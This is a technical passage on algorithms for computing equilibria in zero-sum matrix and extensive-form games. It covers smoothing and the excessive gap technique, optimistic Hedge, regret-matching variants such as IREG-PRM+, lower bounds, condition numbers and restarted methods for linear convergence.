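The column player can always reach this minimum with a single column, so $f(x)$ is the smallest of the column payoffs. In the 3×3 game, suppose the row player plays each of the first two rows with probability $s$ and the third row otherwise. The payoff is then $3s$ in each of the first two columns and $1 - 9s$ in the third. The smaller of these is $f(x)$, which rises with slope 3 up to $s = 1/12$ and then falls with slope −9. Its maximum, the game's value of 1/4, is at this kink.

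A subgradient method repeatedly moves $x$ in the direction that raises the payoff of the currently worst column. Here the slope stays at 3 or −9 however close $x$ is to the maximum, so the steps don't shrink as they would near the maximum of a smooth function, and a fixed step size overshoots.

Smaller steps avoid this but make progress slow. Suppose the strategy falls short of the value by at least $\varepsilon$, the payoff vector has length at most $G$, and the step size is $h$. One step then changes the squared distance to an equilibrium strategy by at most $h^2G^2 - 2h\varepsilon$, where the first term comes from overshooting and the second from moving uphill. Setting $h = \varepsilon/G^2$ minimises this bound and reduces the squared distance by at least $\varepsilon^2/G^2$ per step. A run that starts at distance $D$ therefore needs up to $D^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, or 100 times as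 many for each further digit of precision.

### Rounding off the kinks

Smoothing adds a small penalty to the column player's problem:

$$f_\mu(x) = \min_y \left\{ x^T A y + \mu\, d(y) \right\}$$

Here $d$ is a strongly convex function, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some quadratic. Its smallest value is 0 and its largest is $\Omega$. A common choice for $n$ columns is the entropy function $d(y) = \sum_j y_j \ln y_j + \ln n$, which is 0 for uniform play and $\ln n$ for a single column. The minimising $y$, called the smoothed best response, gives column $j$ a probability proportional to $e^{-c_j/\mu}$, where $c_j$ is the column's payoff. A small $\mu$ puts nearly all the probability on the best columns.

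The penalty lies between 0 and $\mu\Omega$, so $f_\mu(x)$ exceeds the true guarantee by at most $\mu\Omega$. The penalty also limits the curvature of $f_\mu$. The gradient of $f_\mu$ is the payoff vector $Ay$, where $y$ is the smoothed best response. If $x$ moves by a distance $\delta$, the column payoffs change by at most $\lVert A \rVert \delta$, where $\lVert A \rVert$ is the largest absolute entry of $A$. The penalty then limits the change in the smoothed best response to $\lVert A \rVert \delta/\mu$, so the gradient changes by at most $\lVert A \rVert^2 \delta/\mu$. The curvature is therefore at most $\lVert A \rVert^2/\mu$.

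For the 3×3 game, the table lists these two bounds, along with the actual shortfall of the strategy that maximises $f_\mu$.

| $\mu$ | Error bound $\mu \ln 3$ | Actual shortfall | Curvature bound $16/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.0202 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 0.0110 | 0.00202 | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.00110 | 0.000202 | 16,000 |

The last step is to balance error against curvature. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which carries momentum from one step to the next, has an error of about $LD^2/T^2$ after $T$ steps on a function with curvature $L$. To reach a total error of $\varepsilon$, the solver can allow half of it for smoothing, which gives $\mu = \varepsilon/(2\Omega)$ and $L = 2\Omega\lVert A \rVert^2/\varepsilon$. Setting the other half equal to $LD^2/T^2$ gives

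$$T = \frac{2\lVert A \rVert D\sqrt{\Omega}}{\varepsilon}$$

Acceleration is essential because ordinary gradient descent has an error of about $LD^2/T$, for which the same calculation gives $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps again. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) uses accelerated gradient descent on a smoothed maximum as its example of a method that needs about $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

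In practice, the user of this version has to choose $\mu$ for a particular target accuracy, and the run cannot get much closer to equilibrium than that.

### The excessive gap technique

Nesterov's excessive gap technique (EGT), published in 2005, removes this limit by reducing the smoothing as it runs. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2017) gives its steps in full.

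EGT smooths both players' best responses. Let $g(y)$ be the most that the row player can earn against $y$, and let $g_\mu(y)$ be its smoothed version, which is slightly too low. The true quantities always satisfy $f(x) \le g(y)$, and the difference between them is the Nash gap. EGT keeps the smoothed quantities in the opposite order, $f_{\mu_2}(x) \ge g_{\mu_1}(y)$, where $\mu_1$ smooths the row player's best response and $\mu_2$ the column player's. This is the excessive gap condition. Smoothing changes each quantity by at most $\mu\Omega$, so the condition implies

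$$\text{gap}(x, y) \le \mu_1\Omega_1 + \mu_2\Omega_2$$

The solver only has to reduce $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ without breaking the condition. An iteration that reduces $\mu_1$ has four steps, where $\tau$ is a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Compute the row player's smoothed best response to $y$, and mix it into $x$ with weight $\tau$ to get a trial strategy.
2. Compute the column player's smoothed best response to the trial strategy, and mix it into $y$ with weight $\tau$. This is the new $y$.
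3. Start from the row player's response in step 1 and move towards the rows that earn more against the column player's response in step 2. Mix the result into the old $x$ with weight $\tau$. This is the new $x$.
4. Multiply $\mu_1$ by $1 - \tau$.

The next iteration swaps the players' roles and reduces $\mu_2$. Iteration $t$, counting from 0, uses the standard weight $\tau = 2/(t+3)$. Successive reductions multiply $\mu_1$ by 1/3, 3/5, 5/7 and so on, leaving $1/(2k+1)$ of its starting value after $k$ reductions. After 100 iterations, $\mu_1$ is 1/101 of its starting value and $\mu_2$ is 1/51 of its own. The gap bound falls at the same rate.

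With suitable starting values and the entropy function, EGT's bound for a matrix game is $4\lVert A \rVert\sqrt{\Omega_1\Omega_2}/(T+1)$. In the 3×3 game this is $17.6/(T+1)$, so EGT is guaranteed to reach a gap of 0.001 within about 17,600 iterations. The general CFR bound for the same game is $24.2/\sqrt{T}$, which guarantees that gap only after 588 million iterations.

### Mirror prox and optimistic updates

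Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox method (2004) also reaches a $1/T$ rate, but without smoothing the game. In each iteration, both players first take a trial step using the current payoffs. The solver then computes the payoffs at the trial point, returns to the original strategies, and takes the real step using the new payoffs. The output is the average of the trial strategies.

The trial step counters the circling in matching pennies. If the row player starts with heads 60% of the time and the column player with an equal mix, a simple update moves the column player towards tails and leaves the row player unchanged. In mirror prox, the row player's real step responds to the column player's trial step towards tails, so the row player moves back towards an equal mix in the same update.

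Optimistic methods save the extra payoff calculation by using the last round's payoffs as a prediction. The best-studied example is optimistic Hedge. If $g_s(i)$ is the payoff of action $i$ in round $s$, the player chooses $i$ in round $t$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\eta\left(\sum_{s<t} g_s(i) + g_{t-1}(i)\right)\right)$$

so the latest payoff counts twice. The step size $\eta$ stays fixed.

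Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, calculates the constants for payoffs between −1 and 1. With $\eta = 1/2$ and $m$ actions, the row player's regret is at most

$$2\ln m + \tfrac12\sum_t \lVert g_t - g_{t-1}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\sum_t \lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The same bound holds for the column player with $n$ actions. A player's payoffs change by no more than the opponent's strategy does, so adding the two bounds makes the negative terms cancel the positive ones except for the first round's. The regrets therefore sum to at most $2\ln m + 2\ln n + 1$ for any number of rounds, and the gap of the average strategies is at most this constant divided by $T$. For the 3×3 game in its original payoffs, the bound is $21.6/T$, close to the EGT bound. This proof fails for regret matching because regret matching has no such limit on how far a strategy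 can move in one round.

Tsuchiya also proved that the regrets of optimistic Hedge can sum to nearly $2\ln m + 2\ln n$, so a better analysis could remove little more than the final 1 from the bound.

A limited step size may not always be necessary. In optimistic fictitious play, each player chooses the action with the highest total payoff, again counting the latest payoff twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the sum of the regrets stays bounded in 2×2 games with a single equilibrium that uses both actions. The sum also stayed bounded in the paper's 10,000-round runs on 15×15 games. Alternating updates cannot replace the extra payoff, since alternating fictitious play without it has a regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ on matching pennies.

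### Distance functions for game trees

In a game tree, the penalty function $d$ has to work on sequence-form strategies, and the solver must be able to compute smoothed best responses quickly. Samid Hoda and colleagues solved this problem in 2010 by building $d$ from one small function per information set:

$$d(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\, x_{p(j)}\, d_j\!\left(\frac{x_j}{x_{p(j)}}\right)$$

The factor $x_{p(j)}$ is the probability that the player's own earlier choices allow play to reach information set $j$. Dividing the entries $x_j$ by it gives the behaviour strategy at $j$. The function $d_j$ is the entropy function for that strategy, and $\beta_j$ is a weight. Multiplying by $x_{p(j)}$ lets the solver work backwards from the last decisions, solving one information set at a time.

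In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 has a Queen, player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2, and $\mu = 0.05$. The weights are 2 for a player's last decision and 6 for the opening decision.

- Facing a bet, calling is worth 0 and folding −1/6. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{value}/(2\mu)}$, so player 1 calls 84% of the time. The smoothed value is −0.052.
- At the opening, checking leads to that decision and is worth −0.052, while betting is worth 1/6. The exponent now has $6\mu$ in the denominator, and player 1 bets 67% of the time.

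CFR's first update would make player 1 bet and call every time.

The weights must grow towards the start of the game to keep $d$ strongly convex. *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2018) uses a rule that gives a player with several decisions in a row weights of 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, counting back from the last decision. With ten decisions, the first has a weight of 2,046.

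This growth makes the constant in the $1/T$ bound large. The 2017 analysis by Kroer and colleagues bounds the number of EGT iterations by a multiple of

$$\frac{\max|A_{ij}|\; M_1 M_2\; 2^{(d_1+d_2)/2}\,\ln m}{\varepsilon}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the largest possible sums of the entries of the players' sequence-form vectors, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the depths of their decision trees, and $m$ is the largest number of actions at any information set. Suppose two players take turns choosing among three actions, five times each. Then $M_1$ and $M_2$ are 243, and the factors for size and depth multiply to about 1.9 million. In games with many chance moves, the entries of $A$ contain the probabilities of those moves, which offsets part of this growth. Earlier bounds were worse because they also grew with the number of actions at each decision.

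Zhang and colleagues obtained a $1/T$ rate within CFR by using their predictive rule at every information set. Their proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's own choices reach all of that player's information sets with positive probability. Kuhn poker has one, since player 1 can always open with a check. A game has no such equilibrium if a player faces some decision only after making a bet that they never make in equilibrium. The constant in the rate includes the inverse of the smallest of these reach probabilities, so it can be very large.

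*A Simple Numerically Stable Primal-Dual Algorithm for Computing Nash-Equilibria in Sequential Games* (Dohmatob, 2015) avoids the need for a distance function for the tree by moving the linear equations for legal strategies into an enlarged payoff matrix $K$. Each iteration then needs only matrix–vector products and setting negative entries to zero. The method takes at most $2D\lVert K\rVert/\varepsilon$ iterations, where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to a solution and $\lVert K\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $K$. But $\varepsilon$ measures how nearly the optimality conditions hold, and the strategies may violate the equations slightly, so a user has to convert them into legal strategies and measure their Nash gap separately.

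### Tests against CFR

In 2017, Kroer and colleagues compared EGT with CFR and CFR+ on Leduc poker with 6, 10, 16 and 30 cards. In all four games, EGT had the smallest gap for any given number of tree traversals. An earlier version of EGT had overtaken CFR only after many iterations, and took longer to do so in larger games. CFR+ needed no tuning, but EGT's improvement depended on tuning the starting smoothing values by hand, because those the theory required were far too cautious.

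The 2018 test used two endgames that Libratus had faced, with 54 million and 176 million terminal histories. All methods ran on a graphics processor, and the CFR variants used alternating updates. Kroer and colleagues tried two practical versions of EGT. Both began with a tuned amount of smoothing and always reduced the larger of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The aggressive version also replaced the cautious weights $2/(t+3)$ with a constant 1/2, which halves the smoothing at each step. If a step violated the excessive gap condition, this version undid it and tried again with a smaller weight, which happened about 15 times per run.

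The target was a Nash gap of 1 mbb/g, or an exploitability of 0.5 mbb/g. The iteration counts for the last three methods come from the smaller endgame.

| Method | Products per iteration | Iterations to target | Products to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | 2 | about 400 | about 800 |
| EGT, aggressive steps | 4 or more | about 400 | about 1,800 |
| CFR with clipping, plain average | 2 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
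| CFR | 2 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| EGT, standard weights | 3 | about 3,000 | about 9,000 |

A product is one calculation of $Ay$ or $A^Tx$, and these calculations took up most of the running time. Aggressive EGT matched CFR+ in iterations but needed more than twice as many products, partly because checking the condition requires an extra product. In the larger endgame, standard EGT was the slowest method, although its curve was steeper than those of the two slower CFR variants.

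### Why the better rate often loses at moderate precision

CFR+ converges much faster than its $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee in the first few hundred iterations, while EGT's guarantee depends on conservative steps that would be safe on the worst possible game. Practical versions of EGT are less conservative, but they still use one amount of smoothing for each player across the whole tree, whereas regret matching adapts to the scale of the payoffs at each information set.

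Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. They ran optimistic gradient descent at every information set and set each step size from the prediction errors so far. Gradient descent had previously been much slower than regret matching on game trees, but this version performed about as well as their best regret-matching rule on most test games. Its iterations take more arithmetic than those of predictive CFR+, and no method was fastest on every game.

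The $1/T$ guarantee becomes valuable when CFR+ slows down, which it began to do near the end of the run on the smaller Libratus endgame. If aggressive EGT continued from the target in the table at exactly $1/T$, it would need 18,000 products for the next digit of precision. CFR+ would need 8,000 at a slope of −1 and 80,000 at a slope of −1/2. The two methods would finish together if the CFR+ slope were −0.74.

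### Lower bounds

A plain average cannot do better than $1/T$ in the worst case. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved this in 2011 for players who learn only from their own payoffs. In November 2026, Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, showed that the limit grows with the number of actions and holds even if the players see each other's strategies and payoffs. For any pair of deterministic algorithms, there is a game with payoffs between −1 and 1 in which the gap after $T$ rounds is at least

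$$\frac{\log_2 \min(m, n)}{12\,T}$$

provided that $T$ is at least $\log_2\min(m,n)$. With 1,000 actions per player this is $0.83/T$, while the upper bound for optimistic Hedge is $28.6/T$. When both players have the same number of actions, the two bounds differ only by a constant factor, however large the game.

The proof builds the payoff matrix while the algorithms run. In each round, it adds a term perpendicular to every strategy played so far, so the payoffs already received remain correct. One row of the finished matrix always pays 0, and one column holds each of the row player's strategies from these rounds to −1/3. The sum of the players' regrets therefore rises by at least 1/3 per round. Keeping each new term perpendicular to the past strategies uses up about half of the remaining rows and columns, so the construction lasts only about $\log_2\min(m,n)$ rounds. Tsuchiya obtained the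 construction's final form with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The equilibrium of the resulting game is a single row against a single column, so the difficulty does not come from finding the right mixture.

A method that does not output the average of its strategies can beat $1/T$. Speed is measured in queries, each of which returns $Ay$ and $A^Tx$ for strategies that the algorithm chooses. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) gives a method that reaches error $\varepsilon$ in about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous record, from 2025, was $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$. At the new rate, each further digit takes about 4.6 times as many queries, compared with ten times at a $1/T$ rate. Guy Kornowski and Ohad Shamir had already proved that no deterministic algorithm can do better on sufficiently large matrices,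 up to logarithmic factors. These results are for matrix games, and the hidden factors could be large in practice.

Tsuchiya's construction also gives a lower bound of $\frac{1}{48}\log_2\min(m,n)$ queries, even for a rough solution. This bound exceeds one query only if both players have more than $2^{48}$ actions, so its importance is theoretical.

None of these bounds limits how fast an algorithm can solve one particular game, because each proof fixes the algorithm first and then constructs a matrix that is hard for it. The matrices also grow with the number of rounds or the precision. Tsuchiya's construction needs at least 25 rows and columns to cover three rounds, and 10,241 to cover ten. Kornowski and Shamir's bound needs matrices whose size grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. However small the target error, a fixed game never needs more than $\min(m,n)$ queries, because that many reveal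 the whole matrix, so the 3×3 game needs at most three.

The Nash gap of a fixed game is also piecewise linear, so it grows at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest equilibrium. General-purpose bounds don't use this property, but a smoothing method that restarts repeatedly with less smoothing can use it to gain each further digit of precision with roughly the same amount of computation.

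## Getting linear convergence from an iterative method

The number of steps a smoothing method needs is proportional to the distance between its starting strategies and the nearest equilibrium, divided by the target gap. If that distance is always at most a constant times the current gap, a solver can gain each additional digit of precision in the same number of steps by restarting from its current strategies. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has this property, but the constant differs enormously between games.

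### The condition number

In the 3×3 game, the row player's guaranteed payoff has a kink at its maximum, where each of the first two rows has probability $s = 1/12$. Below that point the slope is 3, so choosing $s$ too low by 0.01 lowers the payoff by 0.03, and an error of 0.0001 lowers it by 0.0003. If the peak were rounded, like that of $1/4 - (s - 1/12)^2$, the same errors would lower the payoff by only 0.0001 and 0.00000001, so the distance from the optimum could be much larger than the gap.

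The Nash gap of any finite game, including a game tree, is piecewise linear, because a best response only has to consider finitely many plans. There is therefore a constant κ such that

$$\text{distance from } (x, y) \text{ to the nearest equilibrium} \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \text{gap}(x, y)$$

for every pair of strategies, with distance measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. The smallest such κ is the game's condition number. Some papers put the constant on the other side of the inequality, so their κ is the inverse of this one.

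For the 3×3 game, κ is about 3.3. One of the worst cases is the column strategy (0.067, 0.583, 0.350), which concedes 0.35 instead of 0.25 and lies 0.33 away from the equilibrium strategy. The game is therefore well-conditioned, and clipped and predictive regret matching run slowly on it because of their update rules.

Other games of the same size are much worse. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) uses the game with rows (γ, 0, 0), (0, 2γ, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for a small positive γ. At equilibrium, both players choose their three actions in the proportions 2 : 1 : 2γ, so when γ = 0.000001 they choose the third action less than once in a million rounds on average. If the row player always chooses the third row and the column player always chooses the first column, the row player's strategy is far from equilibrium, but the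 gap is only γ. In this game κ is about 1.87/γ, which is 187 for γ = 0.01 and 1.87 million for γ = 0.000001.

Rarely reached situations in a game tree have the same effect, as in the earlier example where players reach Kuhn poker only once in a million rounds.

### Restarting a smoothing method

Suppose a smoothing run starts from strategies with gap $g$ and aims for a gap of $g/\rho$. The formula from the previous section gives about $2\lVert A\rVert D\sqrt{\Omega}/\varepsilon$ steps for a target $\varepsilon$ and a starting distance $D$. In a matrix game with a Euclidean penalty, $\Omega$ is less than 1 and $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $A$. The condition number limits the starting distance to $\kappa g$, so the run needs at most about

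$$\frac{2\lVert A\rVert\,\kappa g}{g/\rho} = 2\rho\,\lVert A\rVert\,\kappa$$

steps. The gap $g$ cancels, so every stage takes the same number of steps however small the gap already is. Going from an initial gap $g_0$ to a final gap $\varepsilon$ takes $\ln(g_0/\varepsilon)/\ln\rho$ stages. The total is smallest for $\rho = e$, where it is about

$$5.4\,\lVert A\rVert\,\kappa\,\ln(g_0/\varepsilon)$$

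Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm (2008), in *First-order algorithm with ln(1/ε) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games*, introduced this scheme. It wraps an outer loop around Nesterov's smoothing method:

1. Measure the gap of the current strategies and divide it by ρ to get the next target.
2. Set the amount of smoothing to suit that target, and run the smoothing method from the current strategies.
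3. Stop as soon as the gap reaches the target, and return to step 1.

The restarted version uses the same amount of memory as the ordinary method. In tests on matrix games and game trees, it was significantly faster, and its advantage grew at higher precision.

For the 3×3 game, the bound is about 240 steps per digit. Starting from uniform play, it guarantees a gap of at most one millionth after about 1,550 steps, whereas the bound for the excessive gap technique is 17.6 million steps. The next table applies the same formula to the game with the parameter γ. The second column gives the bound for a single smoothing run without restarts, which is $4/\varepsilon$ because the distance between two pairs of strategies in a matrix game is at most 2.

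| Target gap | Single run | Restarts, κ = 187 | Restarts, κ = 1.87 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,000 | 5,900 | 59 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4 million | 13,000 | 129 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4 billion | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 4 trillion | 27,000 | 270 million |

With κ = 187, restarting helps after the first few digits. With κ = 1.87 million, the linear guarantee is worse than the single run's until the gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a user who needs a gap of 10⁻⁶ gets no guaranteed benefit. Restarting does little harm at larger gaps, because the starting distance of each stage is also at most 2, which limits the total number of iterations to about 1.6 times the single run's.

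It is hard to tell in advance which of these cases applies. Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, derived an exact formula for κ in matrix games. The formula requires a maximum over all strategy pairs that are not equilibria, and they note that evaluating a condition number is often as hard as solving the problem itself. The solver doesn't need κ, because it only measures the gap, so the user can run it and count the steps in each stage. If successive stages keep getting longer, the run has not yet reached the linear phase.

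The same argument works for any method with a bound proportional to the starting distance, but slower methods need longer stages. If the gap after $T$ iterations is at most $CD/\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$, each stage takes $(\rho C\kappa)^2$ iterations, so the number of iterations grows with the square of κ. Cai and colleagues' restarted regret matching also converges linearly, but it needs a step size.

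### Which games are well-conditioned

For a game with a single, non-degenerate equilibrium, Anagnostides and Sandholm bound κ by combining three properties:

- the smallest probability among the actions that the equilibrium uses,
- the smallest margin by which an unused action is worse than the used ones,
- how close the payoff columns of the used actions are to being combinations of one another, after one redundant action has been eliminated.

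If any of these is close to zero, the bound on κ becomes very large. The game with the parameter γ has a large κ because the third action has probability only about 2γ/3 in its equilibrium.

A small change in the payoffs usually makes such games much better conditioned. Anagnostides and Sandholm proved this by adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every payoff. With high probability, κ is then at most a polynomial in the numbers of actions and 1/σ, whatever the original game was. Restarted smoothing, the optimistic gradient method and the extra-gradient method therefore converge linearly, with a polynomial number of iterations per digit of precision. The result also means that a small gap in a noisy game implies a small distance to the equilibrium, which helps users who need strategies close to the equilibrium itself.

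The theorem covers only matrix games, which limits its relevance to poker. In a game tree, the rules fix most of the payoff matrix's entries at zero, so adding noise to every entry does not model small errors in the payoffs. Anagnostides and Sandholm expect that the result can be extended to game trees but did not prove it. They also did not try to make the polynomial small. Their analysis improved the known bound for optimistic Hedge, but the new bound is still not polynomial.

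### Restarted primal–dual methods

PDLP, a linear programming solver developed at Google, applies the same idea to general linear programs. Each iteration moves one set of variables along its gradient, moves any values outside their limits back to the nearest limit, and then updates the other set using an extrapolation of the first set's latest change. In matching pennies, these iterations circle the equilibrium. The average over a full circle is much closer to the equilibrium than any single point on it, so restarting from the average begins a much smaller circle.

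A linear program may have unbounded variables, so the ordinary gap can be infinite. David Applegate and colleagues therefore measure progress by the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the current point, divided by that distance. The solver can compute this ratio in linear time and restarts when it has fallen far enough. Anagnostides and Sandholm note that the proportionality between the gap and the distance to a solution, which Applegate and colleagues call sharpness, also gives these methods their linear rate.

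A game in sequence form is a linear program, so a restarted method of this kind can solve it directly. Like Dohmatob's method, it needs no distance function for the tree, but the user must convert its output into legal strategies before measuring the gap. Its speed also depends on a condition number of the whole linear program, including the strategy equations. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a method in the comparison described below, so their results do not show how it ranks against CFR variants.

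### Adding a penalty and moving its centre

Another approach changes the game so that simple update rules stop cycling. Each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty proportional to the squared distance between their current strategy and a fixed reference strategy. The penalised game has a single equilibrium, but it differs from an equilibrium of the original game. Ren and colleagues state that the difference is proportional to the penalty weight, μ, and to the distance between the reference strategy and the original equilibrium. If the solver periodically moves the reference strategy to the latest solution, the difference shrinks to zero even with μ fixed.

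Matching pennies shows how large the effect is. If the reference strategies are a distance $r$ from the equilibrium, and the penalty is μ/2 times the squared distance, the penalised game has its equilibrium at a distance of

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + 4}}\; r$$

from the true one. With μ = 1, each update of the reference reduces the distance to 45% of its previous value, and with μ = 0.1 to 5%. A weak penalty thus needs fewer updates. But it also suppresses the circling less, so the solver needs more iterations between updates.

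The proven results are weaker than this example suggests, because a real solver only approximately solves each penalised game. According to Li and Huang, earlier work proved linear convergence only to the equilibrium of the penalised game. For the original game, it proved either convergence without a rate or a rate slower than linear. Ren and colleagues combine the penalty with CFR and prove that the latest strategy converges on game trees with built-in trembles, again without a rate.

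### A regret-matching rule whose steps cannot grow

Restarts and penalties both add something for the user to choose. The rule of Zhang and colleagues, IREG-PRM+, has no parameters and, like ordinary regret matching, is scale-invariant: its strategies do not depend on the scale of the payoffs. It also keeps the length of each player's regret totals, which acts as an inverse step size, from falling as it can under the ordinary predictive rule. In each iteration, the new rule does the following for each player:

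1. Take the strategy that the opponent's stored totals imply, and use the payoffs against it as the prediction.
2. Add the prediction to the player's own totals, and subtract the same number from every entry, so that the positive entries have the same length as before.
3. Play each action in proportion to its positive entry.
4. When the real payoffs arrive, calculate regrets from the difference between real and predicted payoffs, add them to the entries from step 2, and set negative results to zero.

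Suppose a player has totals of (3, 4), with length 5, and the predicted payoffs are (2, 0). Adding them gives (5, 4), and subtracting 1 from each entry gives (4, 3), which also has length 5. The player's probabilities change from (3/7, 4/7) to (4/7, 3/7). If the real payoffs are exactly (2, 0), the totals stay at (4, 3). If they are (1, 0), the real payoffs differ from the predicted ones by (−1, 0), which gives regrets of (−3/7, 4/7). These are perpendicular to (4, 3), so adding them to the totals increases the length from 5 to about 5.05.

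Under the ordinary predictive rule, a player with the same totals who last played 3/7 and 4/7 would have totals of about (3.86, 2.86) after a correct prediction. This vector has a length of about 4.8, so the player's next step is larger even though the prediction was right.

The $1/T$ proof is similar to the one for optimistic Hedge, but it does not need a step size. Let $\tilde x_t$ be the strategy that the stored totals $R_t$ imply, $x_t$ the strategy the player uses, and $e_t$ the regrets from the prediction error. Zhang and colleagues show that a player with $n$ actions who starts with zero totals has

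$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_t \lVert e_t\rVert^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_t \lVert R_t\rVert\,\lVert x_t - \tilde x_t\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual squared-length bound, applied only to the part of the payoffs that the player failed to predict. The proof obtains the negative term by splitting the prediction into many tiny portions and adjusting the strategy with ordinary regret matching after each one. This produces exactly the strategy $x_t$, but the usual bound counts the predicted payoffs as if the player had earned them with the intermediate strategies. The player uses $x_t$ for the whole payoff and earns more, and the negative term measures the difference.

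A player's prediction error is at most a constant times the distance between the opponent's $\tilde y_t$ and $y_t$. Let $P^2$ be the sum of all these squared distances for both players. Adding the two regret bounds gives

$$0 \;\le\; \text{Reg}_1 + \text{Reg}_2 \;\le\; a + bP - cP^2$$

for some constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. The sum of the regrets cannot be negative, because it equals $T$ times a Nash gap. So $P$ can never exceed a fixed number, however long the run, and neither can the regrets, and the gap of the average strategies falls as $1/T$. The constant $c$ is positive because the length of the totals never falls below its first nonzero value. Since the total movement is bounded, some iteration in the second half of the run must have moved very little, and from this Zhang and colleagues derive a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the best single iteration.

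### What the benchmarks show at high precision

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule on six games: the 3×3 game, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel with four cards per player, and Battleship on a 2×3 board with two turns each. They compared it with DCFR, PCFR+ and a version of gradient descent that sets its own step sizes. They ran every method with simultaneous and with alternating updates, and all except DCFR also with the extra payoff calculation of IREG-PRM+. The plots show the gap against the number of payoff vectors computed, which is two per iteration for simultaneous and alternating updates and four with the extra calculation.

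All methods except DCFR, PCFR+ and the extra-gradient version of PCFR+ consistently showed linear convergence of the latest strategy. As a result, most of them eventually overtook DCFR, which kept a slight lead only on Leduc poker, and only in the comparison of average strategies. A user who needs only a rough equilibrium has less reason to switch, particularly since the new rule takes more arithmetic per information set than DCFR or PCFR+. For a user who needs a small gap, linear convergence soon makes up for this extra work.

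The new rule and the adaptive gradient method also made alternation less important. Their simultaneous versions were not far behind the alternating ones, and sometimes slightly ahead, while the latest strategy of simultaneous PCFR+ did not appear to converge. All six games are small, so these results don't show whether a large poker endgame would reach the linear phase within a practical number of iterations.

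### Why the latest strategy converges linearly

Li and Huang explained the linear convergence for matrix games in 2026. They proved that under IREG-PRM+ the length of each player's vector of regret totals never falls and approaches a finite limit, which they call norm saturation. The step size therefore settles at a fixed value. They also proved that in every matrix game the latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium. This is a stronger result than the gap going to zero. Kuhn poker, for example, has infinitely many equilibria, and the gap could go to zero while player 1's strategy kept drifting along them.

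Near a unique equilibrium, the set of actions with positive totals stops changing after one iteration. The update then behaves like a gradient method with a fixed step size η on a smaller matrix, which contains only the actions used at equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. The deviation from equilibrium splits into components, one for each nonzero singular value σ of this matrix. Each iteration multiplies a component by

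$$\sqrt{1 - s^2 + s^4}, \qquad s = \eta\sigma$$

This factor is less than 1 only if $s$ is less than 1, so the method can converge only if the step size is below the inverse of the largest singular value. The smallest singular value usually determines the speed, because its component shrinks most slowly. When $s$ is small, gaining one decimal digit of accuracy takes about $4.6/s^2$ iterations.

The next table applies this to the games from earlier in the section, assuming that the largest singular value is $s = 0.7$ once the run settles. The last column repeats the bound for restarted smoothing.

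| Game | Largest σ divided by smallest | Iterations per digit, IREG-PRM+ | Steps per digit, restarted smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 game | 2 | 40 | 240 |
| γ = 0.01 | 60 | 33,000 | 2,300 |
| γ = 0.000001 | 600,000 | 3.4 trillion | 23 million |

Both methods compute four payoff vectors per step, not counting the checks on the gap. IREG-PRM+ is faster on the well-conditioned game, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the ratio, while restarted smoothing's grows only in proportion to κ. Linear convergence has no practical use on the last game.

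The formula closely predicted the measured rates. Li and Huang tested it on 216 random games and could determine the limiting step size precisely in 184 of them. All 184 satisfied the condition on the step size, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. However, the formula applies only once a run is close to the equilibrium, and does not bound how long it takes to get there.

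IREG-PRM+ calculates each player's payoffs twice per iteration. A version that needs less computation uses the payoffs from the previous iteration as its prediction. Li and Huang found that this version requires smaller step sizes. The product of the step size η and the largest singular value must stay below $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with simultaneous updates, and below 2/3 with alternating ones. At the fastest possible rate, each iteration multiplies the deviation by $1/\sqrt{2}$, so each additional digit of precision takes about seven iterations. When convergence is slow, alternating updates roughly halve the number of iterations.

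Li and Huang tested these limits on 240 random games. In 16 games, the alternating run settled at a step size between the two limits. When they restarted runs from such points, simultaneous updates moved away from the equilibrium and alternating updates converged to it, as the theory predicts. The single-evaluation rule needed no tuning, and its median convergence speed was 72% of that of an optimistic gradient method with a hand-tuned step size, so it took about 1.4 times as many iterations. All 163 games with a unique mixed equilibrium of the required kind passed a test that certifies linear convergence from a single iteration of the run.

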